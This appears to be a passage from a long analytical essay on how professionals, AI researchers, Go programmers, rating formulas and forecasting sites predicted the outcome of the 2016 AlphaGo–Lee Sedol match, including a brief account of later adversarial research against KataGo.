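One objection at the time was that AlphaGo had first learned from strong human players' games, so it did not start with an isolated style. This only partly rebuts the claim that AlphaGo was insular, because the program might still have stopped improving once it had learned what it could from those games.

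Later versions of AlphaGo are much stronger evidence that self-play was not holding the program back. In January 2017, a version called Master won 60 fast games in a row, most of them against top professionals. According to 361points, it could give the version that played Lee in March 2016 three stones and still win. DeepMind had also made other changes by then, so Master's improvement can't be attributed to more self-play alone. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, is a much cleaner test because it learned entirely from games against itself. It beat the March version 100–0.

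## What AI researchers predicted, outside and inside DeepMind

Most AI researchers could not judge AlphaGo's moves as well as the professionals, but many could read the *Nature* paper and consider how much stronger its methods might make the program. They disagreed more than the professionals did. Some picked Lee, one of the builders of Deep Blue picked AlphaGo, and several well-known researchers would not name a winner.

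### The comparison with chess

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, designed Chinook, the program that solved draughts in 2007. When *Nature* asked him in January who would win in Seoul, he said, "I would put my money on the human", in an interview that *Scientific American* reprinted. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who had learned to play very well, very quickly, but had little experience, and he said that experience had counted for a lot in chess and draughts. He also said that IBM's Deep Blue had started regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 (that machine was its predecessor, Deep Thought), eight years before it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

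Schaeffer thought AlphaGo might beat the best players within a year or two, given more work and computing power. He concluded from chess that a program that can beat professionals is unlikely to be able to beat the champion only a few months later.

In chess, slow engineering work limited progress. IBM's machine examined as many continuations as it could and scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had written. To make it stronger, IBM's team could design new chips to search faster, or find the formula's flaws and correct them by hand.

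AlphaGo depended much less on either, because DeepMind could improve its judgement by further training. Each new version took four to six weeks, so DeepMind had time for three to five between the Fan match and the Lee match. *Nature*'s readers knew about the training method in January, so Schaeffer had some reason to doubt that the chess timetable would carry over.

Go programs had also improved unevenly. According to ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol*, Monte Carlo methods had brought a huge gain in strength, after which there was "no obvious way forward". *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a computer science blog post from the third day of the match, attributes the next "nonlinear jump" to neural networks with many layers. A forecaster who looked at Go instead of chess would have seen long slow periods and sudden leaps, and could not easily have told which the five months after October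 would resemble.

Schaeffer's point about experience is stronger. AlphaGo had played tens of millions of games, but nearly all were against itself, and it had met only one professional in a match. Chess developers learned a lot from losing to strong opponents. The technology news site GeekWire recalled in February that Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and won a year later. The lesson from chess also depends a lot on where one starts counting, since computers beat the champion eight years after they first regularly beat grandmasters, but only one year after their first match with him.

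Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, came to the opposite conclusion from Schaeffer. He said it was hard to tell "from one data point", but that if he had to choose, the computer would win a close match, according to TechYes' *Google deepmind go challenge ai vs lee sedol*. He also thought Lee was at least a couple of classes better than Fan, so he must have believed either that the October games understated AlphaGo's strength or that it had improved a great deal since.

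In the same article, Toby Manning, who had refereed the Fan match, predicted that Lee would win 4–1 or 3–2. He argued that it is difficult to become better than your teacher "just by listening to what your teacher tells you". That would be a good objection to a program that only imitated professionals, but AlphaGo had gone on to improve by playing against itself.

### Researchers who left the question open

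On 28 January the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published reactions from several researchers in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (Conn, 2016). Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, noted that the world's best player was considerably stronger than Fan. But Fan had not won any of the formal games, so Russell could not "predict with confidence that human supremacy will last much longer".

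Bart Selman, another of the researchers, thought superhuman play was now "quite likely" within reach because AlphaGo had combined deep learning with search. Francesca Rossi of IBM and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, mainly discussed how much earlier than expected the result had come. None of the four gave a probability for March, which was reasonable given that their field had just misjudged how long Go would take.

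In CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, published in the week of the match, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud concluded that DeepMind's optimistic prediction might prove reliable. Teytaud's team at the French institute Inria, Tao, had produced some of the first computer wins against professionals, on small boards or with handicaps. The two researchers accepted the experts' view that the October program would have lost to Lee, and noted that DeepMind agreed. But DeepMind also said that its current program was much more powerful, and the researchers pointed out that "only they have the means to test it".

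This short argument considers the March version separately, which most of the professionals' analyses did not. It also assumes that DeepMind's tests measured strength against people and that the company was describing the results honestly, and either assumption could have been wrong.

### What the Go programmers thought

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, announced its victory over Fan on a mailing list for people who write Go programs. The thread that followed, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Huang, 2016), contains some of the most specific forecasts made before the match. Hideki Kato, who worked on Zen, congratulated the team and asked when AlphaGo would gain another 400 Elo points. On DeepMind's own scale, the October version was at least about 400 points below Lee.

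Petr Baudis, the author of the program Pachi, said he would "bet on Lee Sedol any time", provided that Lee got people to explain the weaknesses of computers and did some serious research. His main concern was the *semeai*, or capturing race, in which two groups of stones have surrounded each other, neither can survive on its own, and whichever captures the other first lives. The outcome depends on counting the empty points next to each group, sometimes over a long sequence where one move out of order reverses the result.

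Programs that sample continuations tend to handle these fights badly. If only one exact sequence works, most sampled games will miss it, and their average result can be very wrong. Baudis thought AlphaGo had made up for this weakness with "great intuition" but hadn't solved it. He had found no complicated fight in the Fan games, so he thought they couldn't show that the weakness was gone. If Lee could bring about a long capturing race, or several unusual life-and-death positions at once, Baudis expected AlphaGo to "collapse just as current programs would".

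Huang replied that there had been a capturing race in the fourth game and that AlphaGo had read it out. AlphaGo also won nearly every even game against Zen and Crazy Stone and still did well when it gave them four stones, which suggested that its tactics were much better than theirs. He added that he was not allowed to say how strong it was by then. Baudis pointed out that Zen and Crazy Stone were bad at capturing races themselves, so they might never expose the flaw. His objection was sound and applied equally to AlphaGo's games against itself.

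Baudis allowed that he could be wrong in two ways. AlphaGo might have had another fundamental breakthrough since October, or its value network might have a "truly astonishing" ability to generalise to unfamiliar fights. He considered both unlikely. But a few days earlier he had remarked that AlphaGo's approach made unusually good use of extra computing power during training, and Google had plenty of that. He doesn't seem to have considered how much five more months of work might therefore have improved AlphaGo.

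Kato was sceptical too. He thought AlphaGo had left the big problems unsolved, among them complex positions and double kos, where two kos affect each other. He argued that only strong opponents could exploit such weaknesses, which made the games against Fan a poor test. He also wondered why Google had not released the informal games, two of which Fan won, because a program's losses are more informative. In his experience Go programs used about 30 seconds a move under either time limit, so those two losses might be better evidence of AlphaGo's strength than their informal status suggested.

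Darren Cook, another member of the list, passed on several strong players' assessments and thought Lee might be the better bet. But he wasn't sure what to make of how quickly AlphaGo had reached its level. Nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether the company had been lucky with its first ideas or had a lot more to gain from adjusting them in the five months before the match.

### Could the networks see across the board?

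Rémi Coulom's work on Monte Carlo tree search had led to the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo, including his own Crazy Stone. Like Kim and other professionals, he reportedly thought AlphaGo was weak at judging the whole board, but his argument was more technical and was based on how the networks process a position.

The policy network, as Silver (2016) describes it in the *Nature* paper, contains a series of convolutional layers. Each layer calculates new values for every point on the board from the previous layer's values in a small square around that point. In a square of 5×5 points, the outermost points are two steps from the centre, so one such layer can carry information two points in any direction. A 3×3 layer carries it one point. AlphaGo had one 5×5 layer and eleven 3×3 layers, which gives

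2 + (11 × 1) = 13 points.

Opposite edges of a 19×19 board are 18 points apart, so a stone on the left edge could not affect these layers' assessment of a move on the right edge. For a move in the corner, the layers covered a square of 14×14 points, or 196 of the board's 361. They covered the whole board only for moves on the 81 points in the middle.

The arithmetic is correct, but it describes only a single pass through the convolutional layers. AlphaGo chose its moves using a tree search, which repeatedly placed a stone in an imagined position and ran the networks again. This search could account for how distant parts of the board affected each other.

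A ladder shows how this works. It is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group that keeps escaping by one step, so that the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. A single stone in the opposite corner can decide who wins. At the start, that stone may be out of range, but as the search plays out the chase, the ladder gets closer to it and the networks can take it into account. (For ladders in particular, DeepMind had also built the relevant knowledge into the program, as a user noted in DrStraw's forum thread.)

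AlphaGo also had other ways around the limit. Its quick playouts continued to the end of the game, and the final score included every stone. Its value network produced a single number for the entire position, so the network's final layers had to combine information from all parts of the board.

DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo versions with different parts removed give an idea of how much the rest of the program added to the policy network. *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016), by Facebook researcher Yuandong Tian, reprints the Elo ratings of these versions, each running on one machine with five seconds a move.

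| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Both networks, quick playouts and tree search | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without the quick playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The first and last rows differ by 1,373 points, so the weaker version should win fewer than one game in a thousand. The search corrected many kinds of mistake, so the figures don't measure the range problem on its own, but they do show that a limit on the policy network was weak evidence of how well the complete program would play.

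Tian's experience with his own Go program, DarkForest, suggests that Coulom was worried about the wrong part of the game. Tian found that a policy network playing without search had a very good sense of the whole board, but that its bad mistakes were local. It neglected groups that were about to die, went wrong in capturing races and started pointless kos. Kato changed his assessment of AlphaGo during the match in a way that fits Tian's finding. After the third game, in the discussion begun by van de Wiel (2016), in *Congratulations to AlphaGo*, he praised its "excellent full-board perspective".

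### Tian's account of AlphaGo's weaknesses

Tian submitted his paper on 14 April, a month after the match. In the abstract he offers to predict AlphaGo's likely weaknesses, but he already knew how Lee had won the fourth game, so his analysis is an explanation in hindsight. It is still useful because he had built a similar program and could say how the failures might arise.

Tian started from the rating of about 4,500 that the AlphaGo team gave the March version after the match. Lee's rating was about 3,500. With a gap of 1,000 points, AlphaGo would be expected to win 99.7 percent of its games, and Lee would have less than a 2 percent chance of winning even one game out of five. Because Lee did win one, Tian looked for reasons why the figure might be misleading.

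One is that it came entirely from games between versions of AlphaGo, which might all share the same weaknesses. Human reviewers might miss these weaknesses because they can no longer recognise weak moves at this level, and professionals would need a great deal of time to study large numbers of internal games.

Training the value network on self-play games could also teach it errors. Suppose a White group is dead if Black plays correctly, but the networks on both sides evaluate it as alive. White may then win, and the value network will learn from the result that positions like this favour White.

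The quick playouts might have corrected some of these errors, since Tian thought playouts were more useful than the value network in complicated fights. But the October version gave the two estimates equal weight no matter how many playouts it had run, so even many accurate playouts could not outweigh a badly wrong estimate from the value network. Tian had also heard, without confirmation, that the March version gave the value network even more weight.

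He used these points to explain game 4. Lee's surprise move 78 ranked only 31st on DarkForest's list of likely moves. AlphaGo's policy network probably rated it low too, so the search had not looked far enough into it. In the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo, said that the program had put the chance of anyone playing the move at one in ten thousand.

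That explains why the move came as a surprise, but not why AlphaGo continued to estimate for more than ten moves afterwards that it was winning comfortably. Tian suspected that the value network evaluated the fight wrongly until Lee had killed a large group of AlphaGo's stones. This seems plausible, though Maddison warned that it was hard to tell which weakness had caused the loss.

Baudis had been close to right about how AlphaGo could lose. Lee got it into a confusing fight and it played badly, but he managed this in only one game, whereas Baudis had expected it to decide the match. Tian was surprised at how good the value network was. Older programs needed special analysis for life and death and for capturing races, but AlphaGo's network had learned to judge most positions well just from an enormous number of examples. This was one of the two possibilities Baudis had mentioned and thought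 unlikely.

### Blind spots in much stronger programs

Later research showed that a Go program can be far better than any human and still have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo stronger than the best human players.

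The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo had a large ring-shaped group of stones and didn't detect in time that the attacker was about to capture the group. Search had made up for many of the limits of AlphaGo's policy network, but more search did not remove this weakness in KataGo. The attacker won 72 percent of the games even when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move.

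People could use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, beat a top program in 14 of 15 games, according to Marcus in *David beats Go-liath*. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs evidently aren't trained well enough to reach it.

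This supports the programmers' general suspicion of self-play, but it is much weaker evidence for their prediction because the conditions were different. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position, and they trained their attacker against copies of the program that did not adapt. They used up to 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training did. Lee had no access to AlphaGo before the match. He had only five games to find its weaknesses, and he lost the first three.

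Baudis had made his bet conditional on Lee getting expert help. Ingo Althöfer, another member of the mailing list, asked DeepMind whether Lee could bring one or two coaches from the computer Go community. They could have told him which kinds of position had troubled earlier programs, but without AlphaGo to practise on, they could not have checked whether those positions troubled it too. A forecaster who predicted a Lee victory because of a weakness in AlphaGo had to believe that the weakness existed, that Lee would find it, and that he could exploit it in at least three games.

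### What DeepMind said before the match

DeepMind's researchers had evidence that everyone else lacked, but they were cautious in public. David Silver, who led the research with Huang, told *Nature* in January that he had not put any money on AlphaGo. He said that the company nevertheless had "a lot of reputation riding on this bet" and would be very disappointed to lose, according to *Scientific American*. He also warned that humans had tricks that DeepMind could not train against. His remarks about the bet suggest that he thought AlphaGo was the favourite, though his warning was close to what Baudis and Kato were saying.

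At about the same time, Hassabis described himself as "quietly confident". A member of the programmers' mailing list took this to mean that DeepMind already had a version at least as strong as Lee by its own ratings, and worried only that Lee might find and exploit some quirk in it. That was a lot to infer from two words, but it agrees well with what DeepMind's researchers said later, which shows that an outsider could learn something from the company's hints.

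At a scientific meeting in Washington in mid-February, Hassabis quoted the players' odds of less than 5 percent and said why he thought they were wrong. "What they don't realize is how much our system has improved," he said, according to GeekWire. He made his remark about the company's internal tests at the same meeting.

Around the same time, a user in DrStraw's thread reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo's evaluation needed to improve by "two notches" for the match, which the user took to mean two handicap stones. Hassabis may have been describing the gap between the October version and Lee. If he meant the version DeepMind had by then, he was much less optimistic than his other comments suggest.

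He told the Guardian that AlphaGo's chance of winning was "around 50%". He sounded no more certain on the eve of the match. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, he told reporters, "We need to see if there is any weakness we don't know about," and said the company would find out how the system coped with "a genius like Lee".

Hassabis's 50 percent was well above the professionals' figure, but the size of the gap depends on whether they meant the chance of winning each game or the match. Maddison later recalled that outsiders had given AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance in each game. If the chance was the same in every game, AlphaGo had less than a 1 percent chance of winning the match. A 5 percent chance of winning the match would instead mean about a 19 percent chance in each game. People who repeated these numbers rarely said which they meant, though AlphaGo was a clear underdog either way.

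### Was 50 percent an honest estimate?

DeepMind may have been more confident than it let on. The team later gave the March version a rating of 4,500, which implied that AlphaGo was almost certain to win. If Hassabis had a similar figure before the match, he either strongly distrusted it or publicly understated AlphaGo's chances. He had reasons to understate them, because a match that either side could win attracts a bigger audience, and a company that announces a 90 percent chance of beating a national hero will look foolish if it loses.

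But DeepMind had good reasons to distrust a rating based on games between programs. In February, users in DrStraw's thread discussed how the company might check AlphaGo's progress against people. One expected DeepMind to test the program anonymously on Tygem, a Go server where many professionals play. Another thought that was unlikely, because players there were already looking out for AlphaGo and had mistaken Huang's account for it.

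Maddison's account after the match supports the more innocent explanation. He told the University of Toronto that the team had "internal tests that gave us confidence", but its last good measurement against a human was the Fan match. It didn't know how the March version would compare with a player as strong as Lee. As a member of the winning team, he may have exaggerated the suspense. Still, the explanation fits what the company had said before the match about hidden weaknesses, and game 4 showed that this concern was justified.

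AlphaGo's 4–1 win is only weak evidence that 50 percent was too low. If the two sides had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had about a 19 percent chance of winning at least four of the five games.

For someone making a forecast in February, Hassabis's statement about internal tests was more useful than the 50 percent. It was a reason to give AlphaGo a better chance than the professionals did. He could have said nothing about the tests, and misrepresenting them would have been risky because millions of people would see within weeks how well AlphaGo played. A company might still have made such a statement after bad results, to keep up interest in the match. Forecasters also had no way to work out how much better AlphaGo's chances were, because DeepMind had not disclosed who or what it had played in those tests, the number of games or the scores.

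## Forecasts from ratings and past rates of progress

DeepMind kept its test results secret, but it had published a rating for the October version, and Lee's rating was public. A forecaster could use those two ratings to estimate AlphaGo's chances without judging its moves. Other forecasters had used the rate at which Go programs were improving to predict when computers would master the game.

### From a rating gap to a chance of winning

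In the Elo system only the gap between two ratings matters. The weaker player's expected score in one game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)).

The games in Seoul were very unlikely to end in a draw because White's compensation included half a point. A player's expected score was therefore the chance of winning. That chance is 50 percent when the players have equal ratings, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds against the lower-rated player by ten.

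Suppose AlphaGo wins each game with chance p and loses it with chance q = 1 − p. It can win three games in a row (p³), lose one game before its third win (3p³q) or lose two before its third win (6p³q²). Adding these gives

chance of winning the match = p³(1 + 3q + 6q²).

Lee and AlphaGo were to play all five games whatever the score, but that doesn't affect who wins the match.

The *Nature* paper rates the October version of AlphaGo at 3,140. Lee was rated about 3,500 on Go Ratings, a website that ranks professionals by their results. (In late January it listed him fifth in the world, at 3,515.) With a gap of 360 points, AlphaGo's chance of winning each game is 1/(1 + 10^0.9), or about 11 percent, and its chance of winning the match is about 1 percent. Hassabis showed a gap of at least 400 points at Oxford, which lowers the chances to 9 percent or less per game and under 1 percent for the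 match.

The formula printed in the *Nature* paper gives a different forecast, with AlphaGo having a 29 percent chance of winning each game and a 15 percent chance of winning the match. It uses the constant e, about 2.72, where the usual formula has 10. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper equates a 230-point gap with a 79 percent chance of winning, which fits the usual formula, while the printed one gives 64 percent.

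### How DeepMind tied its scale to human ratings

Most of DeepMind's ratings came from games between programs at five seconds a move. Those games measured the gaps between programs, but not how the programs compared with human players. To make that comparison, DeepMind set Fan's rating at 2,908, his figure on Go Ratings when it submitted the paper, and added the results of his ten games against AlphaGo. It counted formal and informal games alike and ignored the different time limits. AlphaGo had won eight of the ten, which on its own implies a gap of 241 points, compared with the published gap of 232.

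The comparison with Lee therefore depended on ten games against Fan, of which AlphaGo won eight. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for that win rate runs from about 48 to 95 percent, so the October version's rating could have been between Fan's own and about 3,430. Ratings in that range would give it a 3 to 40 percent chance of winning each game against Lee.

Leaving out the informal games would have made AlphaGo look stronger. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* calculated that a player needs an 87 percent chance of winning each game to have an even chance of winning five in a row. That would give the October version a rating near 3,240 and about an 18 percent chance in each game against Lee. A weaker program could also have won all five games by luck, so this estimate is not the minimum the poster called it. At DeepMind's own rating, AlphaGo would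 sweep five games against Fan about 31 percent of the time.

Fan's rating was also unreliable. Another poster in the thread said it was based on only 11 games, two of them wins, with the last played in December 2014. Go Ratings also left out many preliminary games, so it measured lower-rated players like him poorly (*Fan Hui*, a later forum thread). One sceptic noticed that the site placed Andy Liu, a Western professional, 300 points above Fan and ahead of several famous Asian players. Someone replied that Liu had only five games on record, four of them wins.

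The user who gave that reply suggested in the same thread that Fan's strength was better judged from the ratings of Western professionals as a group, nearly all of which were below 3,000. Even if Fan was the strongest of them, he would not be far above 3,000. If his true rating was 3,000, the October version's estimated rating rises to about 3,230, and its chance of beating Lee rises to 18 percent per game and 4 percent for the match.

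A member of the math-fun mailing list reached a similar conclusion from AlphaGo's two informal losses to Fan, arguing that Lee, who was rated 600 points above Fan, would not have lost two games to him. The rating formula broadly supports this, since it gives a player of Lee's strength less than a 4 percent chance of losing two or more of ten games to Fan. The informal games were very fast, which probably made upsets more likely, but the losses are still decent evidence that the October version was weaker than Lee.

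None of these corrections shows how strong AlphaGo was in March. Rémi Coulom, who ran Go Ratings and wrote Crazy Stone, was later asked about rating programs over time. He replied that there was no real way to model how a computer's strength varies, and that "each new version should be considered a different player" (Rémi, 2017). By that rule, the version of AlphaGo that played Lee had no public rating when the match began.

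### Other forecasts in the same units

The formulas also convert the verbal forecasts into probabilities. Lee's forecast on 22 February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 may have been less extreme than it sounded. If he meant only that one of those scores was more likely than not, he needed about a 69 percent chance of winning each game, and AlphaGo would have had an 18 percent chance of winning the match.

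His remark on 5 March that 5–0 would be the natural result was much stronger. For a clean sweep to be more likely than not, he needed at least an 87 percent chance of winning each game, which would make him at least 98 percent likely to win the match. Three days later he said he would probably not win 5–0. His chance in each game had to drop only slightly, to just below 87 percent, for that to be true, so he could still have been nearly certain of winning the match.

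A small advantage in each game also becomes a larger one over a five-game match. To have a 65 percent chance of winning the match, roughly what some forecasting crowds gave AlphaGo, it needed only about a 58 percent chance of winning each game. That corresponds to an Elo lead of about 56 points over Lee, so AlphaGo would have had to gain a little over 400 points since October.

The match formula assumes that the forecaster knows p, and outsiders did not. Suppose someone thought there was an 80 percent chance that AlphaGo had not improved, leaving it with an 11 percent chance of winning each game, and a 20 percent chance that it had improved enough to win 80 percent of its games. Its average chance in a single game is then 25 percent. Putting 25 percent into the formula gives AlphaGo about a 10 percent chance of winning the match, but the correct figure is about 20 percent, because an improved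 AlphaGo would be stronger in all five games. Even a forecaster who thought a big improvement unlikely should therefore have given AlphaGo much more than the 1 percent chance calculated from its October rating.

### When experts expected computers to master Go

Long before AlphaGo was known, people had guessed how many more years Go programs would need to beat top professionals. Four of these forecasts were either cited often afterwards or deserved to be.

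| Forecaster | Year | What would happen | Basis | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Programs surpass the best humans | Trend in programs' strength | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | A program wins without a handicap | Personal judgement | About 2024 |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | A program beats the world champion | One dan a year, if that continued | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Programs surpass the best humans | Personal judgement | 2020 at the latest |

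Coulom's forecast is the most famous. At a 2014 tournament in Tokyo, where he had taken Crazy Stone, Alan Levinovitz of Wired asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, but he added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan about a year and a half later. Levinovitz thought the caveat wise, because Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had said much the same in 2007. Hsu's forecast of 2017 turned out to be good, and Coulom's was bad mainly because it moved the date back to 2024.

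Others soon dropped the caveat. Big Think summarised the Wired article under the words "Experts predict" and said that computer dominance was at least ten years away. The *Nature* paper then described a win over a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". It cited the Wired article and two surveys of game programs, by Jonathan Schaeffer in 2000 and Martin Müller in 2002. The surveys were too old to show what experts thought in 2015. By the end of the Seoul match, Google was describing AlphaGo's win as coming "a decade earlier than many predicted".

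Schaeffer and Müller gave a newer opinion in *Go-bot, go* (2014), written with Kishimoto. They wrote that progress had been slower over the past few years but that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters, and they gave no date. The article also helps explain why people who knew the field well did not foresee AlphaGo. The three researchers argued that judging a Go position was so hard that the best solution was to skip evaluation and let random playouts decide, whereas AlphaGo used a value network to evaluate positions.

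In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that amateur-level programs had been gaining about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's ratings allow a rough check. The *Nature* paper equates one amateur dan with about 230 points and rates Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs it tested, at 1,929. Lee was nearly 1,600 points higher, or about seven dan. At one dan a year from late 2015, programs would have closed that gap in 2022, a little earlier than Bostrom's date. His arithmetic was reasonable, but he made the forecast conditional on the rate continuing, and it did not continue.

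Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend up to 2011 and found that programs would overtake humans in about four years. The forecast was very close, partly by luck, because progress slowed soon afterwards and AlphaGo's jump roughly made up for the slowdown. If he had redone the calculation at the start of 2015, he would probably have arrived at a later date.

Bowling, who led the group that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, was asked at a conference in early 2015 how long superhuman Go would take. He said five years at most. He was right, but an upper limit is easier to get right than a specific date. The forecast also became widely known only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan, and people are more likely to recall such a conversation when the prediction has come true.

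The accuracy of these forecasts also depends on when computers are considered to have passed humans. Most people would say March 2016. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie in May and a stronger version appeared in October. By that measure, Yamashita's forecast was two years early instead of one. Grace also estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play.

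### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

Between the news of Fan's defeat and the Seoul match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote an analysis arguing that the "decade early" story relied on a few people's gut feelings. He knew of no rigorous survey of computer Go experts, and the experts who had spoken disagreed. Besides Bowling, he mentioned a gathering of game AI specialists about a year earlier, where people generally thought that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Before AlphaGo, he and others had also said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. Brundage thought the few forecasts that extrapolated from data had done better, as research on forecasting already suggested they would.

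His second argument was that AlphaGo had resources that earlier programs lacked, so a fair comparison had to allow for them:

- **Hardware.** Against Fan, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), far more computing power than anyone had reported using for Go.
- **Data.** It learned from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server.
- **People.** Between 15 and 20 researchers worked on it, while Facebook had one or two people on its Go program.

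The past trend in computer Go came from small teams using small computers, so it could not be used to predict what a large team with a huge computer would achieve. Brundage conceded that AlphaGo might still be a few years ahead of that trend. He wasn't sure it was ahead of a trend that accounted for team size and computing power, because hardly anyone had tried to model one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, read the same news differently. He called the result a break of "at least one decade faster than trend" and said it was a sign that the time left before very powerful AI might be short. He also thought it refuted the idea that progress always follows a smooth curve and that new algorithms never cause sudden jumps. He attributed the figure of a decade to the *Nature* paper, but the paper describes what people had previously thought, not a trend. Bostrom's projection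 of about 2024 supports Yudkowsky better because it was based on a measured rate of progress.

DeepMind's ratings give a rough estimate of the jump. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, or a little over five years of progress at one dan a year. That is a large break from the trend, but about half the size given in the slogan. Other programs were also improving quickly. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, a dan above the programs in DeepMind's test, and Facebook's program had gained two or three dan in a few months. AlphaGo's lead over these newer programs was perhaps a year smaller.

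Brundage was right that the hardware mattered, but most of the effect came from the first few GPUs, which many research groups could have afforded. With a single GPU and two seconds a move, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,181, just one dan ahead of Crazy Stone. On a single machine with eight GPUs, its rating was 2,890, about four dan ahead of Crazy Stone. The big cluster added only 250 points, or about one dan.

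Older programs would probably have gained much less from the same hardware. One forum user said that The Many Faces of Go, a program that also used random playouts, gained one or two dan from ten times the computing power, and guessed that another tenfold increase would add about half a stone. Another recalled that MoGo had run on up to 3,200 processor cores with little benefit. If this is right, AlphaGo's ability to get stronger with more computing power was itself an advance in method, and subtracting the effect of hardware would remove part of that advance. Brundage's point about effort is harder to answer, because a forecaster can't predict from a trend when a rich company will take up a problem, though by late 2015 it was publicly known that Google and Facebook were working on Go.

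### Projecting the five months to March

AlphaGo had to gain about 360 points between October and March to draw level with Lee. At the old rate of one dan a year, that would have taken about 19 months, until the spring of 2017. Several people arrived at a similar date without making this calculation. A member of a chess programmers' forum said in the thread *Go has fallen to computer domination?* that they would bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee in 2017 but were not sure about March 2016. Chou and Schaeffer had expected much the same.

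AlphaGo's own record suggested a much faster pace. A user in the thread about who would win had second-hand evidence that it was about 3 dan by British standards in February 2015 and the equivalent of 9 dan by October. The user guessed, "just for fun", that AlphaGo would be around 13 dan in March and beat Lee 5–0 if it kept improving at that rate, or might reach 11 dan and win 3–2 if its progress slowed. Six dan in eight months is three quarters of a dan a month, and the 360 points AlphaGo needed are about one and a half dan, so it could have slowed by more than half and still caught up in time.

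Others in the thread objected that nobody knew whether the February and October versions had run on the same hardware. One user asked why progress over the next few months should be linear when Go programs had always improved unevenly. Another suggested that DeepMind would have trained AlphaGo until it stopped improving before showing it to a professional, unless the company was in a hurry to beat Facebook. This was reasonable in January but became much less convincing in February, when Hassabis described the Fan match as a routine check.

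Some people expected the extra strength to come from more computing power. A poster on the chess forum thought Google might use ten or a hundred times as much against Lee, which would put the last few hundred points "well within reach". In the *Nature* paper, however, going from 112 GPUs to 176 had added 61 points, and going from 176 to 280 had added only 28. More hardware during the games was unlikely to close a gap of 360 points, so the improvement would have to come from better networks. There was some reason to expect better networks, because most of the KGS games that the October version learned from were between amateurs, and the owner of a large collection of professional games said he had given DeepMind a copy in December.

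## Forecasting sites, polls and bets

Two forecasting websites each combined probability estimates from large numbers of people, and both forecasts favoured AlphaGo. Go players in an online poll heavily favoured Lee. Some of these figures are less reliable than they look, because they date from after the first game or come from one person's report years later.

### Good Judgment Open and Metaculus

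Good Judgment Open is a public site where anyone can give a probability for a future event and revise it as often as they like. The company that runs it grew out of a research project that competed in forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community. The project called its forecasters with the best records superforecasters, and some of them also use the public site.

On 2 February 2016, Good Judgment Open asked whether AlphaGo would beat Lee in their five-game match. The site's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) records 1,224 forecasts by 571 people, compared with an average of 160 people for older questions. The final forecast was 98 percent for AlphaGo, which by then had won the first two games and needed only one more. The question closed at 1 a.m. GMT on 12 March, three hours before the third game was due to start according to Google DeepMind's *Press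 release AlphaGo Feb222016* (2016).

On 8 March, before the match began, the site reportedly gave AlphaGo a 65 percent chance of winning. That figure comes from a comment posted years later in an online discussion, not from the site's own summary of the question. The commenter also said the forecast had been fairly stable since early February. GeekWire reported in mid-February that the site gave AlphaGo a little more than a 50–50 chance, so the lead may have been smaller for part of that time.

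The same commenter reported that the forecast on Metaculus, a newer site of the same kind, was also stable, at 64 percent. According to another comment in that discussion, the site's histogram showed a fair number of people at 20 percent, but more than 80 percent of forecasters had chosen a higher figure.

Metaculus also ran two related questions. One, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), opened on 22 December 2015, five weeks before the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan. It attracted 131 forecasters and ended at 90 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast had been 30 percent before the news, although AlphaGo had already won the Fan match in private in October. The final forecast stayed below 100 percent because people disagreed about whether that match was official enough to count.

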